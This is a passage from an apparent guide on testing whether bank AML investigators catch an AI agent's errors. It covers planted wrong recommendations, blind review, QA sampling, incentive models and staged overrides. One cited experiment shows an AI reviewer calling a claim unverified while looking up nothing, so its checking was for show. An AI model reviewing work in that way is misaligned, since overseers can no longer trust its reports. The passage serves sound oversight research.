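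This habit may already have led to wrong closures in July. An investigator who has correctly closed forty alerts on beach cafés may close the next one without opening the file. Suppose blind reviewers applied the correct policy to all 1,080 closures and found 54 that investigators should have escalated. Override precision would be 95%. But if the 120 escalations that investigators accepted were all sound, then 174 of the 1,200 alerts deserved a fuller investigation, and investigators closed 31% of those. The bank would have to reopen the 54 cases separately, because correcting the instruction does not reopen them.

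## Testing whether investigators catch the agent's mistakes

In the café example, the bank found its 54 wrong closures only because other people judged the same alerts again. The override log contains the errors investigators caught but not the ones they missed. To measure the missed errors, a bank needs cases with a known answer or a second judgement on ordinary cases.

| Method | What the bank does | What it estimates | Main weakness |
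|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases | Puts known wrong recommendations in the queue without notice | Detection rate (d), and false-override rate (f) if the bank adds correct controls | Seeds may be easier to catch than real errors |
| Blind review | Has someone judge a random sample of alerts without seeing the recommendation | Agent error rate (e) | Reviewers disagree about the right answer |
| QA of agreements | Rechecks accepted recommendations as well as overrides | Missed errors | Errors are rare, so the sample has to be large |
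| Withheld recommendations | Hides the recommendation on a random share of alerts | The recommendation's influence on dispositions | Influence may be good or bad |

### Planting a wrong recommendation

To create a seeded case, the test team takes an alert whose correct disposition nobody would seriously dispute and introduces one error. In the restaurant alert, the team could leave the card receipts in the file, drop them from the agent's summary and set the recommendation to "close". If a file contains two errors, an investigator can override because of one, miss the other and still get full marks. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used a similar method to test whether people notice mistakes in a language model's reasoning. The researchers inserted one error into each otherwise correct chain of steps and checked by hand that there was only one.

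The team should also decide in advance what counts as a catch. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) planted eight defects in an AI's plan and data analysis, and graders counted a defect as caught only if they could tie it to the participant's own words. An investigator who escalates a seeded alert because "customer is new" has reached the right disposition without finding the error. Such cases belong in d, but the bank should report them separately.

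Controls are correct recommendations that the team has verified and delivered in the same way as the incorrect ones. Without them, an investigator who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

No test case may lead to a real report or affect a real customer. The safest starting point is a copy of an old alert with a fictitious customer. That customer has to exist in every system the investigator might check, or the first search will reveal the test. A hidden marker should block whatever the sign-off would normally trigger, such as a SAR, an account freeze, a letter or a new training example for the agent. Planting a wrong recommendation on a live alert would look more authentic, but if the investigator accepted it, a possible launderer would go unexamined until somebody restored the correct disposition, and a payment held for a sanctions check could be released before then.

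### What 130 catches out of 200 can show

Suppose a bank plants 200 wrong recommendations and 400 correct controls among a month's 10,000 real recommendations. Investigators override 130 of the 200, so d is 65%. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 200), or about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 72%. They also override two of the 400 controls, so f is 0.5%, but with so few overrides the 95% interval is relatively wide, from about 0.06% to 1.8%.

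The interval for d assumes 200 independent results, so it is too narrow if a few investigators account for most of the misses. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) simulated a study of AI assistance with 16 workers doing 15 tasks each. The 95% intervals that ignored differences between workers contained the true value only 88% of the time.

The test also gives little information about individual investigators. With 20 investigators, each gets ten seeds, and someone who catches six could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

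The team's 65% may be an average of very different catch rates. Suppose 100 of the seeds contradicted a fact on the investigator's screen, and the other 100 left out a record that the investigator had to open. Suppose also that investigators caught 92 of the contradictions but only 38 of the omissions. If four in five of the agent's real errors are omissions, a better estimate of d is 0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 38%, or 49%.

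Omissions are hard for AI reviewers too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions.

### Fictitious threats in airport luggage

Airports already run seeded tests on a large scale. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's belongings and records whether the screener spots it. Many countries require the system. At many airports that follow EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

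The images do not always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from one European airport. The screeners found about 34% unrealistic, either because of how the system had placed the object (some seemed to pass through other items) or because they thought no terrorist would hide a weapon that way (for example, a gun on top of a small purse). They found 8% of the images unrealistic when the threat was inside a bag and 65% when it lay among loose items in a tray. A bank's seeds will probably also be more convincing in a thick, untidy file than in a bare one.

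Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected threats, which the researchers think probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. But screeners who do well on projected threats also do well on a certification test, so the hit rate is more reliable for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would catch. Similarly, if a bank's detection rate rises from 65% to 75% on comparable seeds, the improvement is more believable than either figure.

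Airports also insert fake threats into X-ray images because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Inserted targets partly reverse this effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find either of two rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, students found 69% of the real targets without extra trials and 74% when the researchers mixed in extra trials with known targets. Most of the gain was for the letter used in four-fifths of the extra trials, which students found 79% of the time, up from 71%. The improvement for the other letter could have been chance.

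If 3% of the agent's real recommendations are wrong, adding the 200 seeds and 400 controls raises that share to nearly 5%. Investigators may look harder during the test, especially for errors like the planted ones, which would change the catch rate being measured. Planting a few varied errors throughout the year gives a fairer figure than planting many at once each year, because any extra vigilance is then part of normal work.

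Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, especially on missed targets. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision makes people more reluctant to report a rare target, but most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A bank can instead tell investigators about the seeds they missed, which shows them that there was something to find, without confirming each routine closure.

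In alert review, this applies more to comparing names and birth dates on a sanctions match, which is fairly close to visual search, than to judging whether the amount of cash a café takes in is plausible. Seeding is also no replacement for a second reader where a miss would be very serious. In a breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

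### Seeds unlike the agent's real errors

Even convincing planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compared the two in a system that turns questions into database queries. Automated checks that used a language model as judge stopped 70% to 90% of planted errors, while the system's overall score stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model itself had produced. These checks were software rather than people, and the system was already stopping at least a third of the correct answers before anyone planted errors in them. Still, a bank whose investigators catch 65% of planted errors has good reason to expect them to catch a smaller share of real ones.

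If a bank has a language model write the planted mistakes, they could be realistic but too uniform. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), human judges mistook 164 of 196 AI-written programs for students' work. The AI's bugs were mostly neat, single mistakes, whereas 28% of the real students' programs contained errors that did not fit the study's named categories.

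The agent's own past errors make better seeds. Errors that blind reviewers found among accepted recommendations are a harder test than errors from the override log, which investigators have already shown they can catch. A bank should also vary the size of the error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos detected 29% of planted errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off.

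### Blind review and the right answer

To estimate the agent's error rate, e, the bank draws a random sample of reviewed alerts and gives the original records to someone who sees neither the agent's work nor the investigator's sign-off. It then compares that person's dispositions with the agent's. If blind reviewers find 24 wrong recommendations among 800, the estimate is 3%, with an interval of about 2% to 4.4%.

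This test treats the blind reviewer as right, but experts often disagree. For *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators judged the same 50 suspected errors by clinical AI systems. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.28 on whether the decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. Agreement would probably be higher on a random sample of alerts, because most are easy. But most recommendations are correct, so even a low rate of mistaken objections can distort the results. If blind reviewers catch every real error but also reject 2% of correct recommendations, a true error rate of 3% will look like about 5%, and investigators will seem to miss more errors than they do.

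The usual remedy is to have two people review each alert separately and a third settle any disagreement. The bank can also let reviewers mark alerts where either disposition is defensible, and calculate e with and without them. It has to leave such alerts out of the seeds because they have no agreed answer, which is another reason to expect d to be lower in ordinary work than on seeds.

Police and prosecutors could settle some of these disputes, but banks seldom hear from them. Banks can use the outcomes they do learn about to test their reviewers. When a subpoena names a customer whose alert the bank closed, the bank can add the old file, as it stood at the time, to a blind reviewer's ordinary work. If blind reviewers close it too, the records may have contained no sign of the crime, or the whole team may be missing the same signs. These cases are too unrepresentative to give an error rate.

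### Predicting the override rate

With estimates of e, d and f, the bank can predict its override rate from the formula given earlier:

R = 0.03 × 0.65 + 0.97 × 0.005 = 2.4%

That would be about 244 overrides in 10,000 reviews. Suppose the log shows only 90, or 0.9%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the predicted rate is about 1.2% even at the low ends of all three intervals. If the agent made 300 errors, investigators caught at most 90 of them, or 30%, compared with 65% of the seeds.

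The seeds may have been too easy, or investigators may have recognized them. The blind reviewers may have been stricter than bank policy requires, which would inflate e. Or investigators may be correcting the agent by sending recommendations back, which the log doesn't count as overrides. It makes sense to start with this last explanation, because the bank can check it from its own records in an afternoon.

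An override rate of 2.4% in the log would be reassuring but would not confirm the detection rate. Investigators would produce the same override rate if they caught 40% of errors and wrongly overrode 1.25% of correct recommendations, and two overrides among 400 controls can't rule that out.

The bank must also remove the test cases before it calculates R. Including them would give 222 overrides in 10,600 reviews, or 2.1%, which is close enough to the prediction that nobody would notice the problem.

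### Checking agreements as well as overrides

A QA team has to sample accepted recommendations as well as review overrides, because the errors that investigators missed are among the recommendations they accepted. Suppose QA checks all 90 overrides and finds that 75 were justified. It also checks a random 600 of the 9,910 accepted recommendations and finds 14 wrong, which implies about 231 missed errors in the month. The detection rate for real errors is 75 ÷ (75 + 231), or about 25%. Because the sample contained only 14 errors, the plausible range is roughly 16% to 37%, but even 37% is far below the 65% from the seeded test.

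This estimate comes from the agent's real errors, so artificial seeds can't distort it. It can still be too favourable if QA staff know that the agent and an investigator agreed on a case. QA staff should receive accepted and overridden cases mixed together, and record their own disposition of each case before seeing the agent's or the investigator's.

Missed errors also vary in seriousness. Ten missed structuring cases may matter more than a hundred closures with the right outcome but the wrong reason code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record how severe each defect in AI-generated work is and whether it was found during human review, after review, or once the work was in use. A bank could likewise record each error's severity and whether it was found at sign-off, in QA or through a later alert.

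### Hiding the recommendation at random

The bank can also measure how much the agent's recommendations sway investigators. For a random share of alerts, it can log the agent's recommendation but show the investigator only the records.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk tool's bail recommendation in a random selection of cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when it was hidden and 24.5% when it was visible. So the judge would have agreed with the tool about 70% of the time without seeing its recommendation, and seeing it raised agreement by less than six percentage points. It did not make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate, and by some measures the tool alone would have done worse than the judge.

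If a bank's investigators disagreed with 5% of the agent's recommendations when these were hidden but overrode only 0.9% when they were visible, seeing the recommendation would remove about four-fifths of the disagreement. Investigators might be correcting their own mistakes or dropping sound suspicions. A blind review of both groups of alerts would show which was more common.

Investigators may also carry habits from one alert to the next. After a year with the agent, they may be out of practice at reading a raw file. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) show in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that hiding recommendations case by case gives biased results if people become over-reliant, grow tired of alerts or gradually learn when to trust the tool. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with such changes. They recommend randomizing people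 rather than cases, so that some always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Comparing people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it shows whether using it has affected their skills.

Few banks have enough investigators to fill all those groups, and few would leave some investigators without an agent for months. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers a more practical check. It recommends regular practice without the machine and a periodic count of the seeded faults that reviewers catch unaided. An investigator who catches an error unaided but misses it when the agent makes a confident recommendation has the skill to catch it and is deferring to the agent.

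### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice have similar measures under different names. Over-reliance, or accepting wrong advice, corresponds to 1 − d, and under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, corresponds to f. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, eight of which reported how often people agreed with the AI. Raees and Papangelis point out that this rate doesn't show whether the agreement was appropriate.

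Two newer measures require recording the person's answer before they see the AI's advice. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person stayed right when their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switched to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.

Suppose investigators record a provisional disposition on 100 seeded cases before they see the wrong recommendation, and 70 of those dispositions are right. After seeing the recommendation, they keep the right disposition on 55 of the 70 and correct themselves on 5 of the other 30. The detection rate is 60%, and relative self-reliance is 55 ÷ 70, or 79%. Investigators switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 15 cases and were wrong both before and after in 25. Better training might help with the 25, but reducing the 15 requires changing how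 the agent presents its case or how safe people feel contradicting it.

Some experiments use simpler measures of influence, such as the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their answer to match the AI's. A high switch fraction could be good or bad, depending on how often the AI is right. The results of these experiments may also not carry over well to banks, since 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used lay people or crowd workers.

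### Reading time and opened records

Banks already log review time and opened documents, so checking these takes much less work than running a seeded test. Kovrr's *Human in the Loop* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, suggests comparing the median review time with the time needed to read the inputs. A 1,500-word file takes six minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a median of 40 seconds means most investigators are not reading it all. They may not need to if a birth date alone settles the match. Kovrr calls a very low override rate combined with very short reviews the strongest available sign that review has stopped working, but describes seeded cases as the only direct test.

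Longer reviews are only modest evidence of better ones. In Lijo's model of checking, if an error takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). With κ at five minutes, a 30-second review finds about 10% of errors, a five-minute review 63% and a 15-minute review 95%. But the formula assumes that the investigator searches steadily throughout, and one can't confirm that from a log.

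A list of the records an investigator opened is more specific. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI model checked financial briefs written by another AI and could look up the original figures. The reviewing model was told that 3% of the briefs contained an error, when 30% did. It looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure afterwards. When the model was given the true rate, no wrong figures remained. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected it. In a further 40 reviews, Lijo told the model to treat the 3% claim as unverified. In 26 of them, it described the claim as unverified and then checked nothing, so cautious comments in a bank's free-text field may not show that an investigator checked anything.

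People are less consistent than that model, and may open the right record without understanding it. Combining the document log with a seeded test shows how often this happens. Suppose in 52 of the 70 missed seeds, the investigator never opened the record that exposed the error. Those investigators may need more time, or a screen that shows them the record. In the other 18, the investigator opened the record and still accepted the recommendation, so the bank should ask how they interpreted it.

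## Why investigators hide disagreement or stage it

An investigator who opens the record that exposes an error and still accepts the agent's recommendation may have misread the record, or may have seen the error and decided that raising it wasn't worth the trouble. Investigators whose managers want more overrides can also override more often without finding any more errors. The override rate therefore depends on what investigators gain or lose by disagreeing, as well as on what they notice.

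### The price of an override

Accepting a recommendation may take one click, while overriding it can take a reason code, a paragraph of free text and, if the override is upward, a file for the next investigator. Polish caseworkers faced a similar imbalance, since they had to justify a profile only when they changed it. Throughput targets make this imbalance worse. An investigator who has to clear 60 alerts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each, so an override that takes an extra 25 minutes uses up the time for more than three other alerts.

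QA can also discourage overrides. If QA staff start from the agent's recommendation, an acceptance looks right by default, while an override is a discrepancy that the investigator has to defend. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, models a firm that can't observe the truth and so judges a worker's report by comparing it with the supervisor's own opinion. This gives the worker a reason to make an effort, but also a reason to report what the supervisor probably thinks. In alert review, the investigator hardly has to guess what the QA reviewer thinks, because both can see the agent's recommendation.

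Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that an optimal contract can secure both effort and honesty. Even if they are right, a bank can't assume that an ordinary QA scorecard secures both.

An override also attaches one person's name to a judgement. If an investigator rejects a correct recommendation, the log records who did it, when and why, whereas the agent's vendor and the managers who approved the agent may share the blame for a wrong recommendation that an investigator accepts. The detailed records a bank needs to study its overrides therefore make disagreeing riskier for investigators.

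Disagreeing may also achieve nothing for the investigator. *Trust Is Not Oversight*, an essay by sarahusk, describes an apparently invented analyst who at first pushes back on about 30% of money-laundering alerts. The analyst notices that this has never changed an outcome, and by June pushes back on only 8%. The essay attributes the drop to growing trust in the system, but objections that change nothing would also discourage someone who distrusted it.

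### How a recommendation changes the weight of an error

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models decision-makers, such as judges and doctors, who choose between a safe action and a risky one. They dislike making mistakes, and dislike them more when they have gone against a recommendation. For an investigator, escalating a case is the safe action and closing it is the risky one.

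Suppose a needless escalation carries a loss of 1 and a wrong closure a loss of 4. The investigator should then escalate when the chance that the alert deserves it exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If the agent recommends closing, and criticism for going against its advice adds 1 to the loss from a needless escalation, the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. If the agent recommends escalating, and going against its advice adds 5 to the loss from a wrong closure, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

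The agent's reasons may be good evidence, and a sensible investigator considers them when estimating the chance. The extra penalty is a separate influence because it moves the threshold without adding evidence. An investigator who has read the agent's reasons and still puts the chance at 25% ought to escalate, but will close the alert if the agent recommends closing it.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as this penalty grows, people tend to follow recommendations more and make worse decisions, because they stop acting on information that only they have. In some settings they would do better with no recommendation. The penalty could come from audits or public criticism, and it is probably smaller for people who err on the safe side. A judge who jails a harmless defendant may face no criticism, since nobody sees how that defendant would have behaved if released.

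Some evidence for this comes from the courts. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) cites research by Albright in which lenient bail recommendations affected judges' decisions even when the underlying risk information was the same. The judges may have felt that the recommendation protected them from blame.

In a bank, workload can counteract the fear of blame. An investigator who closes a case that the agent would escalate takes a personal risk but may save someone an hour of writing.

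### When an override is worth the trouble

The model below is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. It combines effort, blame and the chance that the bank discovers a mistake.

Overriding the agent takes effort c. The investigator then loses L if the agent was right, or gains B if it was wrong. Accepting a recommendation takes no effort, but if the agent was wrong, the bank finds out with probability q, and the investigator then loses M.

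Let p be the investigator's estimate of the chance that the agent is wrong. Overriding has an expected payoff of pB − (1 − p)L − c, and accepting has one of −pqM. Overriding is therefore the better choice when:

p > (L + c)/(B + L + qM)

Suppose L = 10, c = 2, B = 0 and M = 40. If the bank discovers only 5% of wrong acceptances, the threshold is 12/12, or 100%, so even an investigator who is certain of an error gains nothing by overriding. If the bank discovers half of them, the threshold is 12/30, or 40%. If investigators bore the full cost of every wrong acceptance, discovered or not, the threshold would be 12/50, or 24%.

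A discovery rate of 5% is not unusually low. In the earlier QA example, staff rechecked 600 of 9,910 accepted recommendations, so they would find only about 6% of the missed errors even if they recognized every one they saw. If QA treats the agent's answer as correct, q is close to zero and the threshold is above 100%.

The table shows how the threshold responds when the bank changes one or two of the costs.

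| Change | Threshold when q = 5% | Threshold when q = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% |
| Overriding takes no extra effort (c = 0) | 83% | 33% |
| Less blame for a mistaken override (L = 2) | 100% | 18% |
| Both of these | 50% | 9% |
| Credit for a correct override (B = 10) | 55% | 30% |

When q is 5%, reducing the blame for mistaken overrides has no effect by itself. An investigator who is sure the agent is wrong isn't worried about a mistaken override but still has to do the extra work, which is as much of a burden as the small risk of discovery. Whatever the value of L, overriding can be worthwhile only if B + qM is greater than c.

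A bank could instead offer a reward, K, for any override, right or wrong. The numerator of the threshold then becomes L + c − K. With K = 6, the threshold falls by half, to 50% or 20%. With K = 12, it falls to zero, so overriding is worthwhile whenever there is any chance that the agent is wrong. Credit for correct overrides also lowers the threshold, but investigators earn it only when they are right.

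These incentives also affect how much investigators read. Suppose 3% of recommendations are wrong and a full reading always reveals which ones. If q is 50%, finding an error spares the investigator an expected loss of 20 and takes 2 in effort to write up, so reading a file is worth 0.03 × 18, or 0.54, about a quarter of the effort of one override. If q is 5%, reading is worth nothing to the investigator, because no error it revealed would be worth overriding.

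Many investigators read files anyway, presumably because they care about the work, but a bank can weaken that motivation. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted to contribute something meaningful, which is difficult for an investigator who mainly confirms hundreds of obvious closures.

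### Overrides for show

When managers watch the override rate, agreeing with the agent can start to look like a fault. The nearest experimental evidence comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), in which 450 freelancers hired through Upwork categorized images with an AI's help. A human resources specialist rated the workers, and the best-rated 30% could return at double the pay. The specialist saw only accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

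Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the specialist couldn't see this and 26.2% when the specialist could, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. When the specialist could see them switch, they were no better at choosing when to follow the AI, and they spent about two seconds longer on their first answers without getting more of them right. All of them knew the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same kind of help.

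The workers seem to have feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement, and they had some reason to. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they marked each other down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner.

The workers in Almog's experiment had no override target and may have sincerely preferred their own answers. The experiment shows that making agreement visible can produce worse disagreement, but it is only indirect evidence that bank investigators would stage overrides. Investigators who wanted to stage them would have several easy ways to do it.

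The easiest override to stage is a trivial change, such as moving an alert from "close" to "monitor" when nobody will do any monitoring. Suppose this takes an effort of 1 and carries no risk. A reward of 2 for any override then makes the trivial change worth making on every alert. The same reward lowers the threshold for a real override only from 100% to 83% when q is 5%. A small reward would therefore produce many staged overrides before it produced many useful ones.

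An investigator can also escalate a harmless alert. The next investigator closes it, and the first appears cautious. This creates more work for the bank than a trivial change does, because somebody has to investigate the case.

Suppose a team of investigators reviews 10,000 of an agent's recommendations, of which 300 are wrong. They override 90 of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones, so the override rate is 0.9%. Managers then set a target of 2%, and the team meets it by also escalating 110 alerts that the agent was right to close. The share of overrides that are correct falls from 100% to 45%, and the same 210 errors get through.

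Timing can reveal staged overrides. If an investigator makes one override in the first 180 reviews of the month and three in the last 20, the last three may have been made to meet the target, but the pattern could also be chance. An investigator who overrides 2% of recommendations at random has about a 0.7% chance of making at least three overrides in the last 20 reviews of a month. In a team of 50 such investigators, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is about 30%.

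The spread of override counts across the team is harder to dismiss as evidence of staging. If 50 investigators each review 200 similar recommendations a month and naturally override 2%, about 22 of them should typically make fewer than four overrides. If the target is four and only three people miss it, many of the others have probably added overrides to reach it.

A bank can also have an unofficial maximum override rate. Managers who promised savings from the agent may treat every override as evidence against it, and investigators can then keep the rate low by arguing with the agent in the chat window until it changes its recommendation.

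### Escalating to avoid blame

Investigators may escalate alerts needlessly because they fear what will happen if a closed alert turns out to involve a crime, not because they want managers to see them disagree.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) describes the same problem between banks and the government. The government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that prosecutors later prove was money laundering, but not for reporting an honest customer. Because the bank can never be sure that a transaction is innocent, a high enough fine will lead it to report transactions that look clean. In the extreme case it reports everything, and the reports don't help investigators choose where to look.

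The numbers in this example are invented, but the formula comes from Takáts. Suppose 1% of the transactions a bank examines are money laundering, and its monitoring correctly classifies 90% of both honest and criminal transactions. A transaction that looks clean then has about a 0.11% chance of being money laundering. If the authorities would catch 5% of unreported cases, the bank's chance of being fined for not reporting that transaction is about 1 in 18,000. If filing a report costs $100, reporting the transaction is worthwhile once the fine exceeds about $1.8 million.

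In this model, raising fines from a low level produces more prosecutions, because banks start to monitor their customers. Beyond a certain point, higher fines produce fewer prosecutions, because useful reports get lost among useless ones. Takáts found a similar pattern in US figures. The number of reports from banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. Other things also changed in those years, including law enforcement's priorities after the September 2001 attacks. But in 2005 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network complained that institutions were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

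JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026) reports that FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programs in April, and that Treasury officials said existing frameworks too often measure success by the volume of policies, procedures and reports.

An investigator deciding whether to escalate an alert is in much the same position as the bank in Takáts's model. Suppose, in the threshold model, that a needless escalation costs the investigator 1 in blame and 2 in effort, but a missed launderer would cost 400. Even if q is only 5%, the threshold falls to 3/21, or about 14%, so six out of seven escalations could be needless. The same person might approve routine name matches against their own judgement and escalate anything that could end up in the news.

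Pressure to report doesn't always reduce the quality of reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks that supervisors inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks they did not inspect. Inspections led banks to file more high-quality reports and more low-quality ones, especially when supervisors took action afterwards. Those banks may have been examining transactions too little before the inspection. More pressure could also help a team that approves everything unread, but harm one that already escalates at the slightest doubt.

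### How tennis umpires responded to review

Almog and colleagues studied tennis officials whose mistakes had become easier to expose. In 2006, professional tennis began to let players challenge officials' calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where a ball landed, and a stadium screen showed everyone the result. Hawk-Eye had already been recording ball positions at some tournaments, so the researchers could compare officials' original calls in 109 matches where players could not challenge them with those in 589 matches where they could.

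Officials began to call more close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. Officials' overall error rate within 100 millimetres of the line was 1.1 points lower, which could be chance, so the prospect of correction by a machine doesn't seem to have made them careless.

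The rules may explain the direction of the change. If Hawk-Eye shows that an "in" call was wrong, the reversal usually settles the point. A mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may argue. Within a match, officials also shifted their close calls toward the opposite call just after Hawk-Eye exposed a mistake, and they shifted more after a mistaken "out" call.

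The tournaments did not introduce challenges at random, so other differences between them could have contributed to the shift. When the researchers looked only at tournaments with matches of both kinds, the shift was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance.

The officials called the ball before Hawk-Eye gave its answer, whereas a bank's investigator sees the agent's answer first. Hawk-Eye is therefore more like QA than like the agent. If a bank's QA staff criticize needless escalations every week but discover a wrong closure only once or twice a year, investigators may start closing more borderline alerts. They would then make fewer upward overrides and more downward ones, and the combined override rate could stay the same.

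Such a shift can matter even if the total number of errors falls. Almog and colleagues calculated that the change in officials' behaviour made Hawk-Eye less valuable if a mistaken "in" call did more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. Missing a launderer could easily do more than four times as much harm as an unnecessary escalation.

### Remedies and ways around them

The most obvious remedy is to require the same short form whether investigators agree or disagree, so that both take the same work. Investigators can get around this by pasting the agent's rationale into the form, so the bank would have to check for copied text. The form also adds work to thousands of easy alerts, which could leave investigators as frustrated as the participants in the study by Faas and colleagues.

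Asking for reasons on a random sample of agreements is less of a burden, but it hardly changes the balance of effort between agreeing and disagreeing. If the bank asks about one agreement in ten, and giving reasons takes 2 units of effort, the average agreement takes only 0.2 units more. The main benefit is that someone who accepts recommendations unread will sometimes have to explain a file they haven't opened. The bank should choose the sample after the investigator clicks "accept", or people will read only the selected files. They could still open the file once they see the question, so QA staff should check which records they had opened before accepting.

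Banks can protect investigators who override in good faith by promising not to count a reasoned override as an error, even if QA later disagrees. Takáts similarly proposes a period without fines for banks that report well. Investigators may use the protection to justify escalating everything, so only reasons that a second person can check should qualify. The promise also has to bind the managers who decide promotions, because investigators who expect those managers to hold a mistake against them will keep quiet whatever the QA policy says.

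A bank can discourage defensive escalation by making it slightly unpleasant, much as Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report. For example, when a colleague dismisses an escalated case, the bank could return it with an explanation to the investigator who escalated it. If this is too unpleasant, investigators will also avoid justified escalations, or ask friendly colleagues not to send cases back.

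Removing individual override targets takes away the main reason to stage overrides, but managers can bring it back with an informal league table. Even without a target, people may change their behaviour if they know someone is watching. In Almog's experiment, telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong track records did not help. A companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found stronger effects among minority participants than among white participants, so publishing individual rates could distort some people's decisions more than others'. It is safer to keep individual rates away from line managers and let QA staff look into extreme cases, such as 2,400 acceptances in a row.

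Rewarding investigators for catching seeded errors greatly lowers the threshold in the threshold model. Suppose a month's work contains 300 real errors and 200 seeded ones, and investigators can't tell them apart. If q is 5% for the real errors and each seed caught earns a credit of 40, the threshold falls from 100% to 44%. A penalty of 40 for each missed seed would lower it by the same amount, but would give investigators another reason to resent the test. Investigators could game the credit by warning each other about seeds or by checking only for the kinds of error the test team tends to plant. Some might override anything doubtful, so the bank should deduct credit for overriding correct controls.

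McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the agent instead, so that it gives no recommendation when it is unsure. Investigators would then have nothing to contradict in the cases where their own judgement matters most. In their model, if the agent withholds recommendations in the right cases, the joint decisions are at least as good as those of the person or the machine alone. A bank could misuse this by withholding recommendations on awkward alerts to keep them out of the override rate, so it should publish how many it withholds.

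The studies by Almog and by Faas and colleagues didn't test these remedies or include bank investigators. A bank could get more direct evidence by introducing one remedy in a random half of its teams and comparing the share of seeded errors each half catches. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in that share from 65% to 75%, it would need about 330 seeded errors in each half, and more if results differ widely between teams.

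## How banks set ranges and act on the figures

A bank that monitors its override rate has to decide in advance which values would be cause for concern. Banks and industry groups have published a fair amount about how to do this but very few numbers, and the best-known numbers have no clear source.

### What banks and industry groups have published

In March 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a toolkit on managing the risks of AI. QA Financial reports that 24 banks and other financial institutions, including HSBC, Citi and DBS, helped develop it. The toolkit has a handbook and a supplement of case studies. According to Rahmat Lim's *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026), the handbook covers governance, risk assessment, controls throughout an AI system's life, and the skills and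 infrastructure these require.

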